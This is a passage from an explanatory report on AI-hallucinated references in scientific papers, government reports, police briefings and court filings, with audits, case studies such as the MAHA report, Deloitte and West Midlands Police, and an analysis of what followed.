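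The university thus held the professor responsible for references that, by his account, somebody else had added. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, also hold every author responsible for the whole paper. In a commentary on Topaz and colleagues' audit, which Retraction Watch quotes, they argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, and they hope this would make authors check more carefully. Renee Hoch of the publisher PLOS is more cautious about calling such references misconduct, because the term implies intent, which is for the author's institution to judge. A journal can therefore reasonably retract a paper without accusing anybody of fraud.

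Senior academics also make these mistakes. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* links to a report on an editorial co-written by editors of a higher education journal. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references named non-existent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. A language model could have produced these errors, but they do not prove that the editors used one.

### Damage to the scientific record

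Careless referencing is much older than chatbots, but the figures from before 2023 are the best evidence that the recent audits found more than this old problem. Zhao and colleagues count only the rise in unmatched references above the earlier rate, which had been fairly steady in all four of their collections until late 2022. Ordinary carelessness could explain that rise only if researchers in very different fields had all become more careless at about the same time.

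Topaz and colleagues found a similar pattern, with about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and 51.3 by the end of 2025, as The Decoder reports in *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Their baseline year came after ChatGPT's release, but the rise began only in mid-2024. They note that papers typically take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, but this explains only part of the delay, since 200 days after the release was still June 2023. The rise from this baseline is good evidence that something new happened, but it cannot show what caused any particular error, so an editor or tutor still has to consider the old explanations.

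Once such a reference is in print, it usually stays there. At the time of the audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. They may not have known about the problem, since the audit did not appear until May and many of the papers were recent, or they may have been investigating without leaving a public trace. Even the Hong Kong paper, which attracted wide publicity, took two months to retract. Still, the low rate of action suggests that publishers rarely find these references in published papers on their own.

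Fabrication rates also vary between publishers. Topaz and colleagues report that one unnamed publisher's rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the cases were concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers. But HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) notes that the audit covered only the open-access part of PubMed Central, so it cannot show that subscription journals do better.

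The greatest worry is that a fabricated study could influence medical treatment. Clinical trials feed into systematic reviews, guideline writers rely on those reviews, and doctors and nurses follow the guidelines. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) quotes Topaz's warning that if a study at the bottom is fictional, "the whole structure inherits it".

Reviewers who conduct a systematic review properly should catch an invented study, because they have to open each study to extract its results. An invented study can more easily get into a looser review article. Its author might write that a drug prevents a complication and cite a trial that a model invented. A guideline panel might then cite the review for this claim without looking up the trial. The panel's recommendation would have no evidence behind it, even if the claim happened to be true. The 57% higher rate of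 fabricated references in review articles is therefore a concern, but it is much less certain that guideline panels go on to cite the affected reviews and base recommendations on them.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Review articles contain fabricated references | Shown by the audit |
| The references stay in print | Shown: publishers had acted on 1.6% of affected papers |
| Unreliable studies enter reviews that inform guidelines | Topaz says this has happened with paper-mill articles, which at least exist |
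| A recommendation rests on a study that does not exist | Feared |
| The recommendation harms a patient | Feared |

The Decoder, Bove and Retraction Watch all discuss the danger to medical evidence, but none identifies a recommendation based on an invented study or a patient harmed by one. This is only limited reassurance, because a false reference is hard to trace through later reviews and guidelines. For now, it is fair to say that fabricated references have weakened the medical literature, but not that they have injured patients.

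Zhao and colleagues also fear that future models will learn today's false references, because developers train models on open-access papers. The evidence for this is weak so far. In the study of 26 models described earlier, the models rarely repeated fabricated references already in print and usually invented new ones.

### Who cites and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues also examined which authors cite non-existent works. They compared papers containing unmatched references with papers from the same period and field. The difficulty was that they could not tell which of the unmatched references came from a model, so they worked with probabilities. If the unmatched share rose from 10 to 14 in every 1,000, as in the earlier example, each unmatched reference today has a 4 in 14 chance of being hallucinated, or 29%, and a 71% chance of being an ordinary failure. They entered these probabilities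 into an equation:

y = α + γ + δ + β × p + θ × q + ε

- y is the characteristic of interest, such as how many papers the last author had published by 2022.
- p is the probability that the reference is hallucinated, and q the probability that it is an ordinary failure. Both are zero for a reference that matches a real work.
- β is the estimated difference in y between hallucinated references and the comparison group. θ is the same for ordinary failures.
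- α is a constant, γ and δ adjust for field and date, and ε is the variation left over.

References from before the chatbots, when p was zero, help separate β from θ. The results for the last author, who is the senior member of the team in many fields, were as follows.

| Collection | Papers published by 2022, against the comparison group | Relative growth in output by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 62.1% fewer | 1.93 times |
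| bioRxiv | 62.6% fewer | 2.22 times |
| SSRN | 73.2% fewer | 3.13 times |
| PubMed Central | 27.4% fewer | 1.33 times |

Authors who cited hallucinated works had published much less than other authors before 2023, but by 2025 they had largely caught up. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models now help inexperienced or careless researchers to produce many papers. That may be right, though researchers who were starting out in 2022 would probably have published more by 2025 anyway. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of hallucinated references. They have fewer colleagues who might notice a false reference, but they may also use models more, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

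To find out whom hallucinated references credit, Zhao and colleagues looked up the authors named in arXiv papers' references. Names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher's profile, so models often invent the people as well. Names that did match tended to belong to prominent researchers, whose work had 58.3% more citations than that of authors in comparable real references. Male names were 6.4 percentage points more common, a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies a rise from about 84% to 91%. They call the evidence on gender suggestive. If the most prolific researchers in these fields are mostly men, a model that favours famous names will favour men even if it takes no account of gender.

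Researchers credited with hallucinated references may not welcome them, and a citation of a nonexistent paper does little for a career. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, was named as the author of one such reference in a Springer Nature journal. The real references in papers containing hallucinated ones probably matter more because there are many more of them, and they also favoured productive and much-cited researchers. If models suggested these references, lesser-known researchers may be losing citations. But inexperienced authors may cite famous work because they know it best, with or without a model.

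These averages over large groups cannot show that a particular author used a model or was careless. A new researcher with one unmatched reference may have cited an obscure report correctly, and the last author of a paper may not have compiled its reference list. Checking only newcomers' references would also miss fabricated sources in papers by experienced researchers. Topaz began his audit after an AI tool he used to polish a manuscript inserted a fabricated source without his noticing. The journal queried the source a few weeks after he submitted the paper.

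### Work for other people

A model can invent a reference in seconds, but disproving one takes much longer. Someone checking a reference can stop once they find the work, but if it doesn't exist, they have to search every likely place. In Xu and colleagues' audit of computer science conferences, the assistants each needed about a month to review roughly 158 flagged references.

Librarians do some of the work of checking references when readers ask for an article they cannot find. Retraction Watch reported in March 2026 that a librarian had found that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article on bowel surgery did not exist. Archivists have a harder task, because many archives have not catalogued everything they hold, and a missing catalogue entry does not prove that a document never existed. The total amount of this work is hard to estimate, since a failed search for one reader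 seldom leaves a public record.

Editors and reviewers encounter false references before publication. The journal editor who rejected a quarter of her January submissions over fake references still had to handle those manuscripts, and honest authors presumably waited longer. The publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch it was investing in technology and specialist staff to catch problematic citations. In the comments below the article, an anonymous reviewer reports finding fabricated references every week and keeping a private list of authors and journals they no longer trust. Such a list is understandable but risky, because an author listed because of a database error or a co-author's mistake has no way to appeal.

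Volunteers also look for false references. Another commenter searched reference lists for works co-authored by "Doe J" and "Smith J", which are common placeholder names, and reports finding more than 300 suspicious articles. One of these articles, in a materials science journal, had at least nine references that the commenter considered hallucinated. Topaz and colleagues' audit would have missed it because the journal was not in PubMed.

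Even a single case can create a lot of work for a university. The Toronto student submitted the first version of the term paper, worth 25% of the course grade, in November 2023. The instructor checked the citations in the second version and met the student in January 2024. The academic integrity office then investigated, and the student met a representative of the dean in April. The university brought charges in September 2024, the hearing took place in December 2025, and the tribunal issued its decision in February 2026. The process took more than two years, and the university's lawyer said the delay was not the student's fault.

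Universities could prevent some of these cases by having students check references before they submit them. The Swedish and South African students had both misunderstood what the tool does, and looking up a few of its references might have revealed the mistake. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier, people learned to distrust an unreliable assistant only when they saw the correct answers. Checking a bibliography gives students the same kind of feedback, along with practice in finding and reading sources. But the experiment used reasoning questions, so it does not show how many references a student would have to check before learning to distrust the tool.

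## Invented sources in government reports and policy

In May 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. issued the US government's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) report on children's health, which was promoted as a "common scientific basis" for health policy. A week later the news outlet NOTUS reported that the document cited papers that do not exist, including the ones on teenagers' anxiety and asthma drugs discussed earlier.

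Public bodies on four continents have published similar errors. Most of the cases in the table come from the news site iAfrica and from *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026), and the last comes from US court papers.

| Document | What was false | Who found it | Evidence that a model was involved | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US children's health report (MAHA), May 2025 | At least 7 references | Journalists at NOTUS | Inferred from invented papers and leftover marks | A corrected version within hours |
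| Deloitte report for Australia's employment department, 2025 | References and, allegedly, quotations | Academics, through the *Australian Financial Review* | Deloitte admitted it | A corrected version and a refund |
| Deloitte health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025 | References | The Independent, a news outlet | Reported by The Independent | A corrected version |
| Threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes | Researchers at a German university | ENISA reportedly admitted it | A revised version |
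| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources | The news site News24 and a civil rights group | The minister's "most plausible explanation" | Withdrawal |
| US funding notices on teen pregnancy, June 2026 | 5 of 7 references | A lawyer for the other side | Inferred from the type of error | A court blocked the policy, on several grounds |

About 9% of the sources in the South African draft were false, compared with an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv. This difference does not show that governments are more careless than scientists, because each of these government documents made the news for its errors, while policy papers with sound references go unreported.

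The shares are also a poor measure of how much harm the errors did, because an invented study might support a passing remark or the main recommendation. The bodies concerned have an obvious interest in saying it supported only a passing remark.

### What changed when the sources changed

Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, attributed the errors in the MAHA report to "formatting issues" that did not "negate the substance of the report". This can be tested by comparing the original with the corrected version, as Tuquero did, to see what happened to each claim once its invented source was removed.

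The new version kept the figures for teenage anxiety and depression because a real report gave similar ones, but it changed a passage on drug advertising. The original cited two non-existent articles for its claims that antidepressant advertisements aimed at teenagers used "vague symptom lists" and were linked to "inappropriate parental requests" for the drugs. The new version says only that advertising "is believed to encourage greater use" of psychiatric drugs among adolescents, citing a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001.

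The claim that doctors overprescribed asthma drugs cited an invented source that listed Harold Farber, a specialist in children's lung disease, as first author. Farber told NOTUS that the claim was an "overgeneralization" of his research. The correction removed the claim's percentages and left only a mention of "evidence of overprescription" of oral corticosteroids.

Leavitt's defence therefore works for only the first of the three claims. Removing a percentage along with its source is more than a formatting correction, unlike fixing a misplaced volume number. NOTUS also found three references to real papers whose findings the report misdescribed, which reformatting would not fix. However, seven faulty references do not show that the whole report was wrong, and many of its claims may rest on sound research.

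The new version, with replacement sources, appeared a few hours after Leavitt's comments, according to iAfrica. The staff therefore probably searched for studies to support sentences they had already written, and such a search can easily miss studies that contradict them.

Nobody in the government confirmed that a model had produced the references. Leavitt passed the question to the health department, which did not reply to PolitiFact. The evidence that a model produced them is still strong, because non-existent papers with plausible details are typical of language models, and the *Washington Post* found ChatGPT's "oaicite" mark in dozens of footnotes, as George notes.

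### Reports bought from consultants

The Australian case is clearer because the supplier admitted what had happened. In August 2025 the *Australian Financial Review* raised suspicions about a report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Academics alleged it contained invented references and quotations. The following month Deloitte told the Department of Finance in an email that "the use of the generative AI tools had resulted in inaccurate outputs", as quoted by iAfrica. The email referred to errors in the footnotes and reference list.

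Deloitte issued a corrected version and refunded part of its fee, but the amount is uncertain. iAfrica puts the refund at $290,000 out of $440,000. However, A$440,000 was worth about US$290,000 in late 2025, so the smaller figure may be the whole fee converted into US dollars. If so, the refund was probably much lower.

In November The Independent reported that a 526-page health care report that Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained fake references produced by generative AI. Deloitte corrected and reissued that report as well. The government's tender documents now require bidders to disclose how they plan to use AI.

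Hiring a consultant adds a second organisation that could catch an invented reference, but it also makes it easier for each to assume that the other has checked. The department did not see the report being drafted and may have hired the consultant because it lacked the expertise. An official needs knowledge of the field to judge whether a study of health staffing is any good, but even one with no training in the subject could search for the study on the day the report arrives and find out whether it exists.

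It is harder to tell whether the conclusions depended on the false material. Consultants also draw on interviews, site visits and their client's own records, so removing several academic references may leave most of a report's evidence intact. Invented quotations may be more serious, because a quotation is often the only evidence offered for what a person or institution said. Deloitte corrected both reports itself, so a client that wanted to know whether the advice still held would do better to ask an independent reviewer.

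### A threat report and a draft AI policy

ENISA publishes "threat landscape" reports that describe current cyberattacks and who is behind them. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German public university, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report (about 5%) were incorrect, according to *Der Spiegel*. According to iAfrica, ENISA admitted that two of its 2025 reports contained AI-hallucinated sources. George more cautiously describes the references as "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous" and adds that a revised version corrected some of the links.

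An incorrect footnote may cite a page that never existed, but it may also give an old address for a page that has moved, a fairly common error before chatbots. The errors found therefore include at most 26 invented sources.

ENISA can reasonably reply that 466 footnotes remain, and that one failed link does not invalidate a description of a well-known type of attack. That reply is less convincing when the footnote supports a claim about a particular incident. A security officer who reads that a group has attacked hospitals in a certain way may want the technical details in the original account to decide whether her own hospital is at risk. If the footnote doesn't lead to a source, she can't tell whether the incident took place.

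In late April, South Africa's minister for communications and digital technologies, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy that would have set up a formal AI ethics board. News24 had reported that several of the journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious", and a letter from the civil rights group Article One had identified at least six false sources. iAfrica describes the withdrawal as the first time a government had formally withdrawn an official document over AI hallucinations.

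Malatsi said "the most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated references without checking them. This is more candid than blaming the format, but it is still a minister's inference about his own department's document.

The argument that the conclusions did not depend on the sources is probably strongest here. Whether a country should have an AI ethics board is largely a political choice, and a government could propose one without citing research, so six false sources do not make it a bad idea. But governments publish draft policies for comment, and anyone checking this one's reasoning would have spent time looking for articles that do not exist. Deleting the six would also not have shown whether the other 61 supported what the draft said about them.

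### Seven references in a funding notice

The US teen pregnancy case is the best documented of the six because the two sides argued about it in court. The Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program gives grants to local governments and charities. By law, three quarters of the grant money goes to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest goes to developing and testing new ones. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) describes what happened next.

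On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, which Kennedy heads, issued new funding notices that would require grantees to teach abstinence and "body literacy", meaning "the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health". By the end of the month the department had also cancelled 53 of the 67 existing grants, as South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) reports. Two counties and two non-profits sued.

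The notices cited seven articles on body literacy. Kate Talmor, one of the lawyers for the counties and non-profits, tried to find them and described the results in a sworn declaration. Two appeared to be "completely made up". Three were not in the journals the notices named, although articles with similar titles had appeared in quite different journals. She did not challenge the other two.

Two of the seven references were fabricated, and the three with the wrong journals are best described as corrupted. Correcting the journals would not have been enough, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). One of the real articles was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, but the department had cited it on adolescents' decisions. Another reviewed fertility-tracking methods of family planning, but the notices cited it for the claim that girls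 who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent.

#### What the judge decided

On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new policy. In one sentence of a 61-page opinion, he noted that the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was describing the type of error and did not find that the department had used a model. The ruling is preliminary, so Cooper decided only what the plaintiffs were likely to prove, and three of the disputed references seem to point to real articles. Crosscheck therefore overstates the ruling when it reports that a federal judge "found" that the department had built its policy on citations that do not exist.

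He had to decide whether the policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the standard by which US courts reject agency decisions that are unreasonable or unexplained. Most of his reasons have nothing to do with the references:

- The notices did not define terms such as "gender ideology" or the "normalization" of sexual activity, so grantees could not tell what to avoid. Hennepin County in Minnesota, one of the plaintiffs, had to guess why it had lost its grant.
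- The department required abstinence teaching from everyone, although the unrebutted evidence before the court was that teaching only abstinence generally does not work. Congress had also set aside a separate $35 million for that approach.
- To justify letting parents withdraw their children from lessons, the department relied on a Supreme Court decision about schools, but many of the programmes operate elsewhere.
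- It cut the length of grants from five years to two and gave extra points to applicants who had never held one, without acknowledging that it was changing course.

Cooper would very probably have blocked the policy even if all seven articles had been real and had supported the text. The department itself acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy, and according to uncontested evidence, no existing curriculum both centred on it and met the other new requirements. The requirement would therefore still have been a poor fit for the three quarters of the grant money meant for repeating existing programmes.

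By contrast, false sources made up most of the published evidence for the department's body literacy requirement, which applied to every grantee. Without the five faulty references, only two supporting articles remained. Even so, the court had many other reasons to reject the requirement.

Crosscheck points out that the errors appeared exactly where the law required evidence and the department had none. That looks suspicious, but it does not prove intent to deceive. Models invent more references on little-studied subjects, so an official who asked a chatbot for research on body literacy could easily have received invented articles and believed they were real.

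#### The government's defence

The department's lawyers told the court that the department could not discuss the merits fully on an emergency timetable. They also said that the law allows a department to revise its priorities, and Cooper agreed. At the hearing, the lawyers added that not every programme would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought this might be sensible, but it was not what the notices required, and a court may consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted.

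The same rule would presumably stop a department from substituting better references after being sued. The White House could quickly replace the MAHA report's sources because that report imposed no conditions on anyone. A department that has attached conditions to public money would probably have to withdraw its notice and issue a new one with real evidence.

In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred the department from applying the policy until a final ruling. He did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had the power to do so. Hennepin County had told him that its partners could not keep their health mentors in schools and clinics unless the county could replace the money. The false references should not be blamed for this, since the department said it cancelled that grant over the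 content of the county's curriculum.

The plaintiffs asked the court on 2 September to have the funds held, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings. On 22 October, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* that the county alleged the government had awarded the funds illegally, and with unusual haste, to a contractor linked to Donald Trump.

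### Why nobody inside noticed

Outsiders found the errors in all six cases, and they had reasons to look that official reviewers often lack. Talmor was trying to win a lawsuit. NOTUS was examining a politically contested report and could telephone the people the report named as authors. Someone in Farber's position can tell without a database that he did not write an article.

A document usually passes through several people in an organisation, who may each check for something different. A lawyer might check that a report is consistent with the law, and a press officer that it is readable. Malatsi promised consequences for "those responsible for drafting and quality assurance", so the South African draft apparently had people assigned to check its quality. Invented references tend to pass this kind of review because they look complete. Tuquero notes that those in the MAHA report had the correct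 format, well-known journals and realistic DOIs. A genuine reference to an old ministry report with no DOI would look worse to a reader who checks only the form.

People often blame time pressure. Chiara Gallese, who researches AI law and data ethics, attributed ENISA's errors to "speed, convenience, and trust-by-default" and to the lack of any compulsory check. Her explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's opinion posted on LinkedIn, not the result of an inquiry. US civilian agencies are also under pressure to use AI. George notes that a White House memorandum directs them to speed up adoption, with minimum safeguards for high-impact systems.

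Lack of time does not seem to be the whole explanation. At two minutes per reference, checking the seven in the funding notices would have taken about a quarter of an hour, and the 67 in the South African draft a little over two hours. Checking ENISA's 492 footnotes would have taken about 16 hours, which is substantial but only two working days for a report that security staff across Europe may use. It seems more likely that nobody had been given the task, or that everyone thought somebody else had done it.

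Even a small random check would have had a fair chance of exposing the problem.

| Document | Faulty references | Chance of finding at least one by checking 3 | By checking 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US funding notices | 5 of 7 | 100% | (only 7 to check) |
| South African draft | 6 of 67 | 25% | 64% |
| ENISA report | 26 of 492 | 15% | 42% |

Only two of the references in the funding notices went unchallenged, so anyone who checked any three would have found a faulty one. Faulty references made up a smaller share in the other two documents, and a careful official could have checked ten of ENISA's footnotes and found nothing wrong.

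These six cases show that review can fail, but not how often it does, because the public never hears about invented references that officials find and remove before publication. The cases also involve documents that journalists, academics or opposing lawyers had a reason to read closely. A routine report on parking or school meals may never have such a reader, so any invented references in it could remain for years.

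Secret intelligence assessments have even fewer readers, and George worries that officials may act on a false statement in one before anyone can correct it. Thousands of analysts in 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, an AI tool the CIA built for working with public sources, and the agency's chief technology officer has warned that models still hallucinate. George acknowledges that there is no public case of invented references undermining a nuclear assessment. This is only mildly reassuring, because the outsiders who exposed the six cases above would not be allowed to read such an assessment.

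### Whether a conclusion can survive its sources

A claim can be true even if the source cited for it is invented, as the teenage anxiety figures show. Dismissing a long report because of a few invented sources would be unfair. Officials also base decisions on law, budgets, consultations and political commitments, none of which depends on a journal article.

The defence still needs testing one claim at a time. The first step is to find every sentence that relies on the false source and check whether other evidence supports it as written. If not, the sentence has to be weakened or removed. The next step is to identify which recommendations relied on that sentence. In the hypothetical brief on Eastmere's buses, for example, the claim that free travel cut truancy by a fifth came from a study that does not exist. The council might still want free buses because they help poorer families, but if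 it had counted on savings from lower truancy to fund the scheme, it would have to redo the budget.

A check of whether a report's conclusions still hold despite its citation errors is reliable only if the list of errors is complete. Journalists and lawyers tend to stop looking once they have enough for a story or a court filing, and invented titles are the easiest errors to find. Citations of real works that don't support the report's claims can therefore remain in the corrected version, where they look more trustworthy because the document appears to have been checked. Before a public body says its conclusions are unaffected, it should check every reference, including whether the real sources support the claims they are cited for.

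Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Tuquero that models often invent references when they find no exact match, "especially if prompted to support a specific point". If an official writes the conclusion first and then asks a model for studies that support it, removing those studies will not change the conclusion, because it never depended on them. The public body would be right to say in its defence that the false references changed nothing, but it would also be admitting that it had presented a decision as based on research when it was not.

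Withdrawing a document can be better than correcting it quickly. A few hours are enough to replace a handful of references, but not to reconsider whether the evidence as a whole supports the policy. South Africa's withdrawal caused a delay, but it at least gave the government the chance to reconsider. For a report that only describes a problem, a prompt correction that lists every changed claim may be enough.

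## Errors in policing, courts and advice to the public

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. In a report to the group, the force said that Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. The force later admitted that it had got the match from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

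### The match that never took place

The invented match cannot have caused the original decision, because the group chose the ban on 16 October and the match appears in a report for its meeting on 24 October. The dates come from Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, an interim letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary. Cooke's team watched a recording of the 16 October briefing and found none of the report's inaccuracies in it. However, the chair said the group would rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so the match was part of the evidence for keeping the ban.

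Copilot may have influenced the first decision through other claims. On 9 October the chair asked the police for clearer reasons. A commander replied the next day with a letter about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, states that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. Cooke adds that the letter's errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

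Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the 24 October report, including these five:

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
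| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official Dutch report mentions one assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Only the first of these can be firmly traced to Copilot. The committee, citing confidential evidence, says that "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, but does not say which. The figure of 5,000 officers can be explained without Copilot. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris, and Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, later called the figure a "professional assumption".

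The errors about Amsterdam all exaggerated the disorder or the Maccabi fans' part in it. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the assessment, and the committee agreed. Readers find a model's false statement especially hard to notice when it fits what they already believe.

The force also had real grounds for concern. It expected large protests and had high-confidence intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves" before the match. But the committee describes the force's assessment of Amsterdam as the "tipping point", because the police had first planned for away fans to attend. The exaggerated account of Amsterdam therefore probably influenced the decision a good deal, and the West Ham match very little. Nobody can say whether an accurate account would have led to a different decision.

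Anyone checking a list of West Ham's results would have found within a minute that the match was invented. The officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report, and some of its contents never went through the force's intelligence unit. According to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, an account of a Commons debate, the force was still considering whether to allow AI and had not authorised it. The advisory group did not challenge the report firmly, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. In November *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about the claims, which the group had not done.

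Guildford then gave Parliament two wrong explanations. On 1 December he attributed the match to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He corrected this in writing six days later. The committee accepted he had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by then, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

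The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she no longer had confidence in the West Midlands police chief (Carey, *Police missed 'global consequences' of Birmingham ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, 2026). He stepped down the same month and received £57,800 on departure (Coventry Observer, *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*, 2026). In August the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

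The supporters lost the chance to see their team, and the ban badly damaged the force's relations with Birmingham's Jewish community. Copilot's errors caused only part of that damage, because the police had also failed to consult local Jewish representatives before recommending the ban. Some of those representatives would have felt let down even if every claim about Amsterdam had been true.

### Counting the court cases

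The longest public record of hallucinations in official proceedings comes from the courts. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began a database of court decisions about hallucinations. It held 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels them. *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that somebody relied on hallucinated material. The total counts decisions, including warnings as well as penalties, and one decision may concern a dozen invented cases. It is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed inventions.

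The number of cases may be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, or about five a day, then 435 for the second and 376 for the third. He attributes the decline to better models and tools, and considers the total fairly small. But decisions reach the database late, so the counts for recent months are too low. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, the November data imply about 1,630 decisions up to mid-May, when the database held only 1,455, so roughly one in nine was still missing. Some of the apparent decline may disappear as more decisions are added.

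Filings could still be inaccurate even if the number of invented cases actually fell, because a filing can cite real cases that do not support its claims.

Most of the people caught have no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American entries on 12 October and counted 885 from people representing themselves (59%) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). The other 20 or so concerned expert witnesses, judges, prosecutors and others. The British pattern is similar. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate collection kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, 64 of the 100 entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Another 18 involve lawyers acting for others, and the remaining 18 are mixed or unclear.

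These shares do not show that lawyers check more carefully, because the number of AI-assisted filings from each group is unknown and may be very large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection cases. If that is close to typical, Charlotin has a point that 2,334 decisions worldwide are not many. However, a filing that shows signs of AI use does not necessarily contain errors, and most errors may go unnoticed.

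The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

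Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. That figure excludes everyone else's time. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, quoted in Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*, warned that false citations waste the other side's money as well as the court's, and may harm the reputation of judges credited with opinions they never wrote. Charlotin says that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they were right on the merits.

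### When a judge or prosecutor makes the error

A judge can reject an invented case cited in a lawyer's brief, but a judge's order that cites one has legal force until somebody gets the order changed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticized two judges for publishing faulty rulings.

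Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each withdrew an order in July 2025. Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix. A defence lawyer wrote to him that the opinion contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Wingate had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education, and the state's lawyers noticed that his order described parties and allegations that were not in the case.

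In letters that Grassley released that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity. In each case a draft had gone out before the usual checks. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law, so the errors did not change the immediate result, but they left the parties with a ruling they could not rely on and had to get corrected.

In the Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial court refused to reopen a divorce in an order that cited two cases that appear not to exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, which is common practice in some American courts. The wife pointed out the problem on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500.

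Few entries in the database involve prosecutors, but their errors can affect a person's liberty. In 2025 the district attorney of Nevada County, California, acknowledged that a prosecutor in his office had used AI to prepare a filing with an inaccurate citation, and said the office had withdrawn the filing. Defence lawyers alleged similar errors in other filings. A defendant in custody is less able than a company to wait for a correction, and depends on a defence lawyer having time to look up every case the prosecution cites.

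Police decisions raise the same worry at an earlier stage. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the IOPC is investigating a senior Derbyshire officer for alleged gross misconduct involving criminal cases. So far this is an allegation about how the officer used Copilot, not evidence that Copilot produced anything false.

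### Why an opponent finds what a colleague misses

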